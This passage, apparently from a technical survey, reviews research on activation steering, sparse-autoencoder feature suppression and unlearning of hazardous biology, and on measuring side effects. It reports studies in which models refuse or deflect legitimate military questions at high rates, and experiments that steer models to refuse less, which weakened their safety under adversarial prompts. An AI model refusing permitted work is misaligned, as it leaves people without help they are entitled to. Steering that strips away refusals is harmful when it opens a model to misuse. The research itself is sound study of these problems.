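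A coach who asks the steered model when to stop a choke in training might also get a vague answer, such as only a recommendation to consult a qualified instructor. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) put 221 legitimate questions written by US Army veterans to 31 public models. They counted refusals separately from deflections, in which a model changed the subject or stayed very general. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8% to 98.2%, and deflection rates from zero to 21.3%. The veterans chose questions that were likely to provoke refusals, so these rates are a poor guide to how models handle everyday military questions.

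Wrong facts would be harder to notice and probably more dangerous. A model could confidently tell a boxer to return to sparring far too soon after a concussion, or teach a self-defence student an ineffective way out of a hold. Steering can change the facts a model states. In an example from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a vector made from a conspiracy theory about the 9/11 attacks changed a model's answer about Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to a secret CIA prison.

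Tests that count refusals miss such errors, as *DART* (2026) points out about XSTest and a larger successor, OR-Bench. In XSTest, Röttger and colleagues counted any direct attempt to answer as full compliance, even if it was inaccurate. A model that had lost most of its knowledge of judo could therefore get a perfect score by answering every question incorrectly.

### Telling lost knowledge from lost willingness

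A steered model that refuses a question about a judo throw may still know the answer, so the refusal alone is poor evidence of what it knows. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared refusals for lack of knowledge with refusals for safety. They used 213 sets of four questions on the same topic: one that the models refused for lack of knowledge, one that they refused for safety, and a close variant of each that they answered. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Steering that makes a model less willing to answer could therefore also make it claim not to know the answer.

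FitzGerald and colleagues had a second model sort refusals by their stated reason. This is useful but assumes the stated reason is the real one. A better test checks the first model's knowledge separately by asking the same question in multiple-choice form, where the model only has to pick a letter.

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) compared open and multiple-choice forms of questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge closely related to hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The two models it studied almost never refused the multiple-choice form. Even when a model usually refused a question in open form, it answered the multiple-choice version correctly about as often as it did for other questions. How often the models refused the open form varied a lot between questions, but had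 no clear relation to what they knew.

Military questions show a similar contrast. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions about lawful military conduct to 21 models, and no model refused more than 1.7% of them. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3% of these questions but 25.8% of the veterans' open questions. The comparison is loose because Johns and colleagues had screened their questions to avoid violence.

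For martial arts, a developer could take questions that the unsteered model answers correctly and ask each one in open and multiple-choice form, with and without steering. If the steered model refuses the open questions but still picks the right letters, steering has caused refusals while leaving the knowledge accessible. If it answers freely but gets both forms wrong, it has lost access to the knowledge. The multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing. With four options, chance is 25%, so a fall from 85% to 55% halves the score above chance, although the raw score falls by only about a third.

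The choice of questions can also help distinguish lost knowledge from refusal. Some questions should use violent words for a protective purpose, such as asking how a referee spots a dangerous choke. *SciHazard* (2026) used this design for science, with 600 harmless questions that reuse the vocabulary of hazardous ones. Other questions should cover belts, scoring or the history of judo, which a model has little reason to refuse. If the model also gets those wrong, refusal is probably not the cause.

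A high multiple-choice score is good evidence that the knowledge is still there, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is gone, as the drop in Claude 3.5 Haiku's score showed. Multiple choice also tests only whether the model recognises the right answer. A model might pick the right grip from a list and still explain the throw badly, so a judo coach should grade some of the open answers too.

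## Turning down biology features found by sparse autoencoders

A steering vector aimed at violence may also suppress judo if its contrast texts are badly chosen. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns thousands of directions from a model's activations, might avoid this problem because it needs no contrast texts. Researchers hoped that some of these directions would be narrow enough to suppress a dangerous subject without impairing related ones.

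### How the training works

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes the method in three steps: collect a model's activations, train the autoencoder on them, and work out what each resulting feature represents. The autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes how much of each feature an activation h contains, using a list of weights e and an offset t for each feature:

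fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + tᵢ)

The decoder has one direction w for each feature, and these directions together form the dictionary. It rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of them plus a constant list b:

ĥ = b + f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

|h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use a little of every feature for every text. The penalty pushes most of the amounts to zero, so each feature has to match some pattern that recurs in the activations.

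A dictionary usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model talk about the bridge.

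The earlier example of the cattle guide shows why sparse autoencoders appeal to anyone who wants to suppress knowledge. When a developer ablated the poisons direction, the guide lost its whole activation. Suppose instead that an encoder reads along the same three directions with no offsets. The guide's reading for poisons is negative, so the encoder turns it into zero, and a developer who then sets the poisons feature to zero changes nothing.

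However, sparse autoencoders are trained only to reconstruct activations accurately using few features at a time. A feature for "infection" may serve this goal very efficiently while covering both hospital hygiene and biological weapons.

### The 2024 experiment on hazardous biology

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to suppress hazardous biology in two of Google's small chat models, gemma-2b-it and the newer gemma-2-2b-it. Later methods have done better, but several of them started from this experiment. For gemma-2b-it, they trained an autoencoder on layer 9 of 18. It had about 16,000 features, about 20 of which were active at a time. For gemma-2-2b-it, they used a public autoencoder of the same size at layer 3.

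To choose features in the newer model, they counted how often each one fired on texts related to biological weapons and on Wikipedia articles. They discarded features that fired on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens, ranked the rest by how often they fired on the weapons-related texts, and took the top 10, 20 or 50. Because the comparison is with Wikipedia, this method mostly finds features typical of biology in general.

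They measured suppression with the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. The older model answered 44% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the 172 questions that the model got right in all 24 orders of the four answers. This filter was imperfect, since the model still got 39 of the 172 right in every order without seeing the question.

The clearest result came from feature 9163 in the older model. It fired on text about evolution, natural selection, mutation and adaptation, all of which a school biology course covers. One test question asked what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The unsteered model gave the right answer a probability above 99%. Setting the feature to zero or to negative values down to −5 wherever it fired made no noticeable difference. The probability of the right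 answer began to fall between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave one wrong answer a probability above 99%. Scores on unrelated questions stayed steady down to −30.

So the steered model had become confidently wrong, like the model that replaced García Márquez with Borges. When Farrell and colleagues reordered the answers, the steered model got 19 of the 24 versions wrong.

They don't establish why setting the features to zero was not enough. Other features may carry the same information, just as many neurons can support one fact. The autoencoder may also have failed to capture some of the knowledge, and turning off its features can't remove what it missed. When they replaced the newer model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, prediction error rose by 0.886, so the model typically gave the correct next token less than half its former probability.

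Negative values have a cost that zero does not. Fixing a feature at −c wherever it fires changes the activation to

h' = h − (f + c)w

In the weapons-related texts, feature 9163 reached a maximum activation of 10.88. With c = 20, a token at that level moves by 30.88 units, and a token that barely activates the feature, at 0.1, moves by 20.1. The weaker token moves about two thirds as far as the strongest one, so much of the precision that made features attractive is lost. Setting the feature to zero would have moved the weaker token less than 1% as far as the strongest.

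Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the push mattered. They still used the biology features as detectors but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. In the newer model, this suppressed biology answers much less and raised general prediction error more. In the older model, it suppressed them about as well as before, possibly because the features served mainly to detect biology and any hard push would then spoil the answer.

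Changing 10 features in the newer model raised prediction error on ordinary web text less than changing 20 or 50. This may be because changing more features disturbs more harmless tokens, each by a large amount. For illustration, if each feature fired on 0.5% of harmless tokens, independently of the others, changing 10 features would disturb about 5% of those tokens and changing 50 would disturb about 22%. However, scores on unrelated multiple-choice questions showed no clear trend with the number of features changed.

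The baseline was representation misdirection (RMU), which retrains a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. At similar levels of suppression, Farrell's method damaged unrelated multiple-choice answers more than RMU did but raised prediction error on web text less. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues later compared the two methods in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), using settings that preserved at least 99% of the unrelated answers. They tested 522 WMDP biology questions that gemma-2-2b-it had answered correctly in every order of the answer choices. The model still answered 59.2% of them correctly after Farrell's method and 50.0% after RMU.

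Both comparisons checked for damage with questions on history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but not on genetics or other harmless biology, so a model that had lost all its knowledge of biology would have scored very well. Muhamed and colleagues also picked 20 features just by searching the features' automated descriptions for biology. These features beat both RMU and Farrell's method when they were turned down only on inputs that activated them often enough.

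### How hard one can push a feature

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined how strongly a model can be steered before its general abilities suffer. The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, and added each feature's direction to the activations at nine strengths between −20 and 20. Between −5 and 5, scores on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research, stayed nearly intact for all 29 features. Outside that range, scores fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

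But features changed answers on other subjects even within that range. Raising a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. The anti-abortion feature did not appear to fire on text about immigration, so this effect could not have been predicted from its label.

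Anthropic attributes the mismatch to the fact that researchers identify a feature by the texts on which it fires, while steering depends on how the feature's direction affects the rest of the computation. A developer could therefore turn down a pathogen feature, see no change in the model's MMLU score, and still have altered what the model tells a nurse about vaccines. Some of the broad effects were welcome. Turning up features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested.

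### Simple baselines and more careful selection

Autoencoder features also steered models less well than methods that need less compute in one benchmark. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of making two Gemma models work a given concept into their answers, using 500 concepts for each of four model layers. A judging model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low. Autoencoder features averaged 0.165, the difference in means 0.239, and asking for the concept in the prompt 0.894.

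The features were also poor at recognising text that contained the concept. They scored 0.695, where chance is 0.5 and the difference in means scored 0.942. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, detection rose to 0.917 but steering fell slightly, to 0.157. This supports Anthropic's point that the feature that best recognises a subject may be poor at controlling it.

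AxBench may make features look worse than they are. Its concepts came from automated feature labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. It also tests adding a concept, so a feature that scores badly at making a model talk about viruses might still be good at stopping the model from talking about them.

Wang and colleagues selected features more carefully in their method, Steering Target Atoms. They collected safe and unsafe answers to the same questions and measured how strongly and how often each feature fired on each set. They kept only features that passed a threshold on both measures and combined them into one steering vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average safety score on two tests from 59.1% to 72.2%. An ordinary vector made by comparing averages reached 70.7%.

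The small gain in safety came with worse arithmetic. With the selected features, Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell from 44.0% to 39.4%, compared with 44.4% with the ordinary vector. Both Gemma models that Wang and colleagues tested also did worse at mathematics with the selected features than with the ordinary vector. Llama's MMLU score hardly changed, so that test alone would have missed the loss. Because the experiment concerned unsafe and toxic answers, it mostly measured what the models would write, and it provides little evidence about whether careful selection can isolate hazardous knowledge.

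### Later attempts on hazardous knowledge

Two 2025 studies chose features by comparing hazardous biology with ordinary biology instead of with Wikipedia. In one of them, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) also noticed that feature activations were rarely exactly zero, so a rule that acts on any positive value acts too often. They raised the threshold slightly. This cut gemma-2-2b's accuracy on hazardous biology from 58.6% to 29.9% and its general accuracy from 57.1% to 55.2%. RMU cut accuracy on hazardous biology to 31.5% with no loss of general accuracy.

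Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, used features to guide a change in the weights. They trained the model so that the chosen features fired less on hazardous text, while a second term in the loss kept its activations on ordinary biology close to the originals. They also tested high-school and college biology, which Farrell and colleagues had left out. These are the percentages of correct answers:

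| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 |

RMU lowered Llama's score on ordinary biology by 9 points and CRISP lowered it by less than 3, although CRISP suppressed more of the hazardous material. This is the best evidence here that features can help to separate neighbouring subjects. The separation was still incomplete, as CRISP reduced Llama's fluency on biology prompts from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2, while RMU reduced it to 0.56. The ordinary biology questions also cover school and college material, which is fairly far from expert virology, so a vaccine researcher might notice losses that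 they don't measure. In the cybersecurity tests, Llama scored 53% on ordinary computer science after CRISP and 55% after RMU, though CRISP again suppressed more of the hazardous material.

Steering may not require autoencoder features. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) steered activations in another open model, Zephyr-7B, without an autoencoder. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to chance, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.9% to 58.1%. However, MMLU accuracy is an average over 57 subjects, so the loss in computer science could be larger.

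*SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, gives researchers a common test for feature-based unlearning. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited other parts of SAEBench but skipped the unlearning test because it requires chat models.

### Why a good label doesn't prevent damage

A feature with an accurate label can still fire on harmless text. "Evolution and adaptation" is a fair description of feature 9163, but turning it down to suppress knowledge of pathogens also affects lessons about finches. Labels can also be incomplete. Among the Gemma features that CRISP selected as hazardous, one was labeled as relating to flowers and another to financial crises. Ashuach and colleagues looked more closely and found that the flower feature also fired on text about viral replication, and the financial one on text about poisoning and terrorism. They suggest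 that the autoencoder may have failed to separate the concepts, or that the automated labels missed part of what the features represent. In either case, suppressing these features could damage answers about gardening or banking.

A topic can also be split over many features. A small dictionary might have one feature for infection, while a larger one has separate features for fever, antibodies and hospital hygiene. Researchers disagree about whether the narrower features are the model's real units or a by-product of training that rewards sparsity. Either way, if a developer turns down only one of them, the others can still support the answer, but turning down all of them adds up their side effects.

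Larger dictionaries could still help if their narrower features separate harmful text from harmless text. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) tested dictionaries of about 4,000 to 64,000 features. They taught four small models facts about invented authors, then suppressed the features most specific to one author at a time. They measured selectivity as the rise in prediction error on that author divided by the rise on the others. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, selectivity rose from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large and from 3.1 to 6.1 in Llama 3.2 1B, but fell slightly in GPT-2 Small, from 2.3 to 2.0.

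The overlap between the features for different invented authors changed in a similar way. Hatua and colleagues took the 2,048 features most specific to each author and measured what share of the active ones fired on both that author and the others. In GPT-2 Large, the share fell from 90% to 47% as the dictionary grew. In GPT-2 Small, it rose to nearly 100%, so the extra features did not help separate the authors. They used invented authors so that the facts to be forgotten would not be entangled with anything the models already knew. Knowledge of pathogens is entangled with the rest of biology, so a larger dictionary would probably help less there.

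## Measuring what else steering changes

The researchers who turned down biology features each chose a few tests for damage, and some did not test knowledge of harmless biology. Other groups have since tried to measure many side effects of steering at once, and to predict them. They mostly steered behaviours such as refusal, bias and brevity, so their results apply only indirectly to knowledge of biology or chemistry.

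### Steering one behaviour and testing the others

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered open models on one safety-related behaviour at a time and then tested many others. The first version, SteeringControl (September 2025), covered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and they later added the smaller Gemma-2-2B. In separate experiments, they reduced bias, reduced hallucinations (made-up statements), and weakened refusals to test their robustness. They measured the results with 18 datasets, which also cover flattery, moral judgement, political views and reasoning.

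They compared five ways of steering. One of them ablates a difference in means throughout the model. Another, affine concept editing, uses the same kind of direction but replaces the reading instead of removing it:

h' = h − (v · h)v + c v

Here c is the average reading along v for texts that don't show the behaviour. If c is 2, plain ablation gives every text an unusual reading of 0, while affine editing sets it to 2. The other three methods add a vector at one or more layers and differ mainly in how they compute that vector.

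Each experiment produced two scores. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. If the score on a dataset goes from y to y', it is

(y' − y) / (1 − y)

A rise from 80% to 90% therefore counts as 0.5, and a rise from 20% to 30% as only 0.125. The side-effect score, which Siu and colleagues call entanglement, combines the changes d₁, d₂, … on the n other datasets:

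√((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Squaring gives one large change more weight than several small ones. Four datasets that each change by 10 points give a score of 0.1, but one that changes by 40 points and three that stay the same give 0.2. Squaring also removes the sign, so a model that became more truthful scores the same as one that became less truthful by the same amount. The score is based on what the model writes, so a high value suggests shared structure inside the model but doesn't show where it is.

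No method did best everywhere. In Llama and Qwen, ablating the difference in means had the largest effect on the target overall and the largest side effects. Affine editing was less effective but had notably smaller side effects. Results also depended on the model and the behaviour. Steering reduced explicit bias more in Qwen than in Llama, and it hardly reduced unsupported factual claims in Qwen.

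Some side effects were large and hard to predict. Weakening refusals lowered scores on simple moral dilemmas by up to 26%, and scores for social behaviours such as flattery fell by up to 76%. Steering against hallucinations shifted political answers by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. Earlier studies of refusal had usually looked for side effects in reasoning or in a test of common misconceptions. Siu and colleagues found fairly small changes in those areas and larger ones in flattery and human-like self-description, which the earlier studies usually did not test.

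Conditional steering, which acts only when an activation resembles a chosen pattern, often reduced the side effects considerably with little loss of effectiveness. If it were used to steer a model away from dangerous knowledge, it should not affect answers about history or tax, but it might affect answers about vaccines, because a question about vaccines could resemble one about pathogens closely enough to trigger the steering.

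### A matrix of 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects in finer detail. They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and detection of harmful intent, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, about 50 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change. The researchers steered with each of these and scored all 67 behaviours.

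For each steering direction, the researchers found the range of strengths at which the text stayed fluent. They then generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five strengths in that range. The prompts included broken code, angry customers and borderline harmful requests. A separate model rated every answer on every behaviour, usually from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the ratings against strength, then averaged the slopes across prompts.

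Multiplying that average by the width of the range gives one entry in what they call the cross-effect matrix. The entry in row i and column j is how many points the rating of behaviour j changes when steering moves behaviour i from one end of its range to the other. Filling the matrix took about 128,000 answers per model.

Between 33% and 50% of the side effects tested were statistically reliable, so steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. A typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clearer explanations of policy made the model show more initiative. Steering in random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain these effects. The number of side effects varied widely between directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours,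 while steering the detection of harmful intent affected only 9.

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Directions that increased initiative also tended to increase explanation and reduce brevity, and directions that reduced initiative tended to do the opposite. Hundreds of side effects that looked separate were therefore partly a single shift between elaborate and terse answers. However, answer length explained at most 19% of the effects, and about half of the reliable effects changed little when Ong and colleagues removed the shared pattern.

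A developer who steers a model away from pathogens and then sees less detailed answers about vaccines could wrongly conclude that the model has lost knowledge of vaccines. It may know as much about them as before but now give shorter answers on every topic. Multiple-choice questions would help to tell the difference.

The ratings warrant some caution. A second judging model ranked answers in nearly the same order as the first. But one of the researchers also rated answers for 15 of the behaviours, without seeing the model's scores, and agreement between the researcher and the model met the study's threshold on only four of the 15.

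### Similar directions can have different effects

Developers sometimes check a steering vector by computing its cosine with the direction of a behaviour they want to protect. The squared-cosine rule also relies on the angle between directions. Across the three models, Ong and colleagues found that the cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained at most 23%. The cosine with the refusal direction, a common safety check, predicted how much steering would change refusals no better.

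The cosine similarity between two behaviours is the same whichever one is steered, but the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs in which each behaviour reliably affected the other, 18% to 26% had opposite effects like these. No similarity measure can predict both effects correctly for such pairs, because it gives each pair a single value.

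An invented example shows how this can happen. Let the steering direction for thoroughness be v = (1, 0) and the one for admitting uncertainty be u = (0.6, 0.8), so that their cosine is 0.6. Suppose the later layers recognise thoroughness along p = (1, −1) and uncertainty along q = (0.5, 1). Each steering direction has the intended effect, since v · p = 1 and u · q = 1.1. The side effects are

thoroughness on uncertainty: v · q = 0.5

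uncertainty on thoroughness: u · p = 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2

Steering a model towards thoroughness also makes it more uncertain, but steering it towards uncertainty makes it less thorough. This is possible because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction that detects it, as with autoencoder features.

### Forecasting a side effect without steering

Ong and colleagues built a forecast on this distinction. For each behaviour they fitted a probe r, a direction along which the activation's reading predicts the judge's rating. They also fitted a table of numbers W that predicts an activation four or five layers after the steered layer from the activation at the steered layer. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

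(W vᵢ) · rⱼ

W estimates what the steering vector becomes by the later layer, and the dot product of that estimate with the probe estimates how steering will change the other behaviour. Fitting W and the probe took fewer than 2,100 ordinary answers per model, without any steering. The method can also cover behaviours that nobody knows how to steer, because the affected behaviour needs only a probe.

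They tested the method on behaviours whose measured side effects they had held back. Among the tenth of side effects forecast to be largest, the method was right 68% to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecast rankings of side effects had an average correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured rankings, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. The forecasts miss a lot, since repeating the measurement would give a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9.

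They were also poor at identifying the largest effects. A simpler rule, assuming that behaviours that had changed a lot under other steering would do so again, did better, but it requires an already measured matrix. Most of the forecasting error seems to come from the probes, because replacing the estimate from W with the actual change in activations helped only modestly.

The forecasts are accurate enough to help a developer decide what to test first, but not to replace the tests. To forecast the effects of steering a model away from dangerous knowledge, a developer would need a probe for something like accurate answers about vaccines. Ong and colleagues fitted their probes to ratings of how a model answers, and did not test its knowledge before and after steering.

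### When more of the same vector does something else

A steering vector's direction can be a misleading guide to its effects, even when only one vector is used. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single steering vector trained to make a model do a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing in a negative tone. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each produce their own task when used alone but an unrelated third task when added together.

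If a direction simply stood for a concept, doubling the strength would produce more of that concept. Adding av does raise the reading along v in proportion to a, but the later layers then process that reading with functions that switch on at thresholds. Several thresholds together can make an effect appear at one strength and vanish at a higher one. Take an invented response to steering at strength a:

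R(a) = max(0, a − 1) − 2 max(0, a − 2) + max(0, a − 3)

The first response is zero up to a steering strength of a = 1, reaches 1 at a = 2, and is back at zero from a = 3 onwards. A second response, with thresholds at 3, 4 and 5, peaks at a = 4. If the first makes the model gloomy and the second makes it rhyme, the same vector produces gloomy prose at a = 2, neither effect at a = 3, and cheerful rhymes at a = 4. A developer who tested only a = 2 would not learn about the rhymes.

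Hewitt optimised the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments don't show how often an ordinary difference-in-means vector does. Hewitt replies that an average isn't more natural in any clear sense, and that optimised vectors often steer better. Ong and colleagues' results are more reassuring about ordinary vectors at moderate strengths. A straight line failed to fit the ratings in 12% to 23% of the cases they checked, compared with the 5% expected by chance, and the curvature was slight.

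The two results are compatible because Ong and colleagues used only steering strengths that kept the text fluent. Suppressing knowledge may need much stronger steering. For the evolution feature in the 2024 biology experiment, a straight line fitted to the results at weaker settings would have predicted almost no change at the settings that caused confident wrong answers.

### Comparing steering with a prompt

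A developer could also prompt the model instead of steering it. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 activation-steering methods against prompting and retraining in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task, as in AxBench, was to work a given concept into answers. AxBench had checked for damage only in relevance and fluency, whereas Yang and colleagues averaged eleven measures of side effects, covering language, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals.

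No steering method made the model express the concepts more strongly than the main prompt did without also causing larger side effects. The main prompt used a short instruction that another model had written for each concept. The table gives some results for the smaller model, all on scales from 0 to 2. Each cell gives the result for English, then the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

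| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

A-PSR learns its steering direction by training and adjusts the strength for each token. It expressed the concepts more strongly than the prompt did, but reduced relevance over four times as much in English. The difference in means did worse than the prompt in every column. Its intended effect was as strong in the other languages as in English, but the losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled, so testing only in English would have badly underestimated the damage.

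Side effects generally grew as steering got stronger. At low strengths, some methods slightly improved scores they were not meant to affect, and steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed the gain. This suggests that the vectors also represented other concepts, because simply disturbing the model should have much the same effect in either direction.

The comparison depends partly on how one weights the eleven measures, which Yang and colleagues counted equally. Some steering methods beat the prompt on particular measures. The experiment also tested adding a concept, and its results may not hold for suppressing one. Steering, like a prompt, leaves the knowledge in the weights, so a developer needs some other reason to accept the extra side effects. One possible reason is that a developer can adjust the strength of steering and get a stronger effect than a prompt achieves.

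A single score can also hide which outputs changed. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering against social stereotypes in models before and after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular use. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs before fine-tuning but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs afterwards, and the aggregate scores didn't show this change. The paper suggests this happens because fine-tuning makes activations point in more similar directions, so it is hard to steer one behaviour without changing others.

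### Three levels of specificity

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, argue that researchers have tested specificity too narrowly, and divide it into three levels:

- General specificity means that the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities.
- Control specificity means that it keeps the behaviours and abilities closest to the target.
- Robust specificity means that it keeps those even when the inputs are unusual or adversarial.

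For a model steered away from pathogens, MMLU would test general specificity, and ordinary questions about vaccines would test control specificity. Vaccine questions with alarming vocabulary or misleading background information would test robust specificity.

Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, and checked whether the models still refused requests that really are harmful. Most methods succeeded and left fluency, MMLU scores and school mathematics largely intact. The models also still refused plainly worded harmful requests about as often as before, with safety scores falling by at most 10 points. Under adversarial pressure, however, safety declined in all four models.

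This happened even though they had designed the steering to preserve genuine refusals. For most methods, they included refusals of harmful requests among the examples used to compute the vector. For another method, they made the vector perpendicular to the direction for genuine refusal, which tended to reduce the loss but did not prevent it. In the model whose activations they examined, disguised harmful requests lay close to harmless ones, so a vector that made the model more willing to answer the harmless questions also affected the disguised requests.

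Goyal and Daumé's other experiment is closer to the problem of preserving knowledge. Language models sometimes ignore a document that contradicts what they learned in training, so Goyal and Daumé steered models to follow the document. The steered models could still largely answer from memory when given no document. But when given a distracting passage, they were more likely to answer from it and get the question wrong. They still had the knowledge, so a test without distracting text would have missed the problem.

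Questions answered from memory are a real test of related benign knowledge, but few of the other studies include such a test. Yang and colleagues tested general knowledge and broad safety, but not the subjects closest to each concept. Ong and colleagues tested related behaviours. Siu and colleagues included expert-level science questions, but their steering had nothing to do with science, so these questions tested general ability. They came closer when they steered models against contradicting a supplied text and checked how often the models made up answers to questions based on Wikipedia. Unlike Ashuach and colleagues, who tested school and college biology, none of these studies suppressed a hazardous subject and then tested closely related science.

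### Steering during training

Developers can also steer a model while they train it. In preventative steering, they add the direction for an unwanted trait to the activations during training and stop adding it once training ends. Because the added direction already produces the trait, training puts less pressure on the weights to produce it.

Researchers tried this on hallucination, a trait that is hard to separate from useful knowledge. To learn a new fact, a model has to start stating something that its earlier training did not support. It does much the same when it hallucinates, so teaching it new facts may also make it hallucinate more. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, using 20 differently worded conversations for each fact. Its accuracy on newly worded questions about these facts rose from about 6% to 93%.

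They then compared two ways of returning hallucinations to their original level. Steering the trained model as it answered reduced accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 37% and substantially lowered its MMLU score. Preventative steering, which is applied during training, left accuracy on the new facts at 79% and largely preserved the MMLU score.

The researchers also used preventative steering while training the model on ordinary medical data that doesn't encourage bad traits. The MMLU score hardly changed, so using the method as a precaution seems to cause little loss of general knowledge. The researchers did not report a separate test of medical knowledge, where a loss would matter most.

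Preventative steering preserved far more of the new facts than steering at run time, although both reduced hallucinations to the same level in the same model. Much of the damage from run-time steering was therefore avoidable, even though hallucination and the new knowledge were closely connected. But preventative steering works on what a model is about to learn, so a developer who wants to remove a model's existing knowledge of pathogens still has to change the weights that hold it.

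## Unlearning weapons-related knowledge and the damage to nearby subjects

The researchers who turned down biology features compared their results with those of RMU, an unlearning method that changes a model's weights. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU together with WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. AI companies already tested their models for such knowledge but kept many of the details private, so outside researchers had no common way to check whether an unlearning method worked. However, detailed questions in a public test could teach readers something about weapons.

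### Testing for hazardous knowledge without publishing it

Academics and technical consultants wrote WMDP's 3,668 four-option questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). For each field, the writers first described how a language model might help someone prepare an attack, then wrote questions that person might encounter. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

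The WMDP question writers avoided publishing dangerous details by asking about closely related knowledge. Some questions cover a precursor, such as the expert virology a person would need before attempting anything worse. Others cover a component, such as one part of a malicious program. In chemistry, where questions on a single topic can range from harmless to very sensitive, the writers stayed near the boundary between the two. They assumed that a model that loses this surrounding knowledge will also lose much of the dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues report some support for this, since models with lower WMDP scores were also less able to help with misuse.

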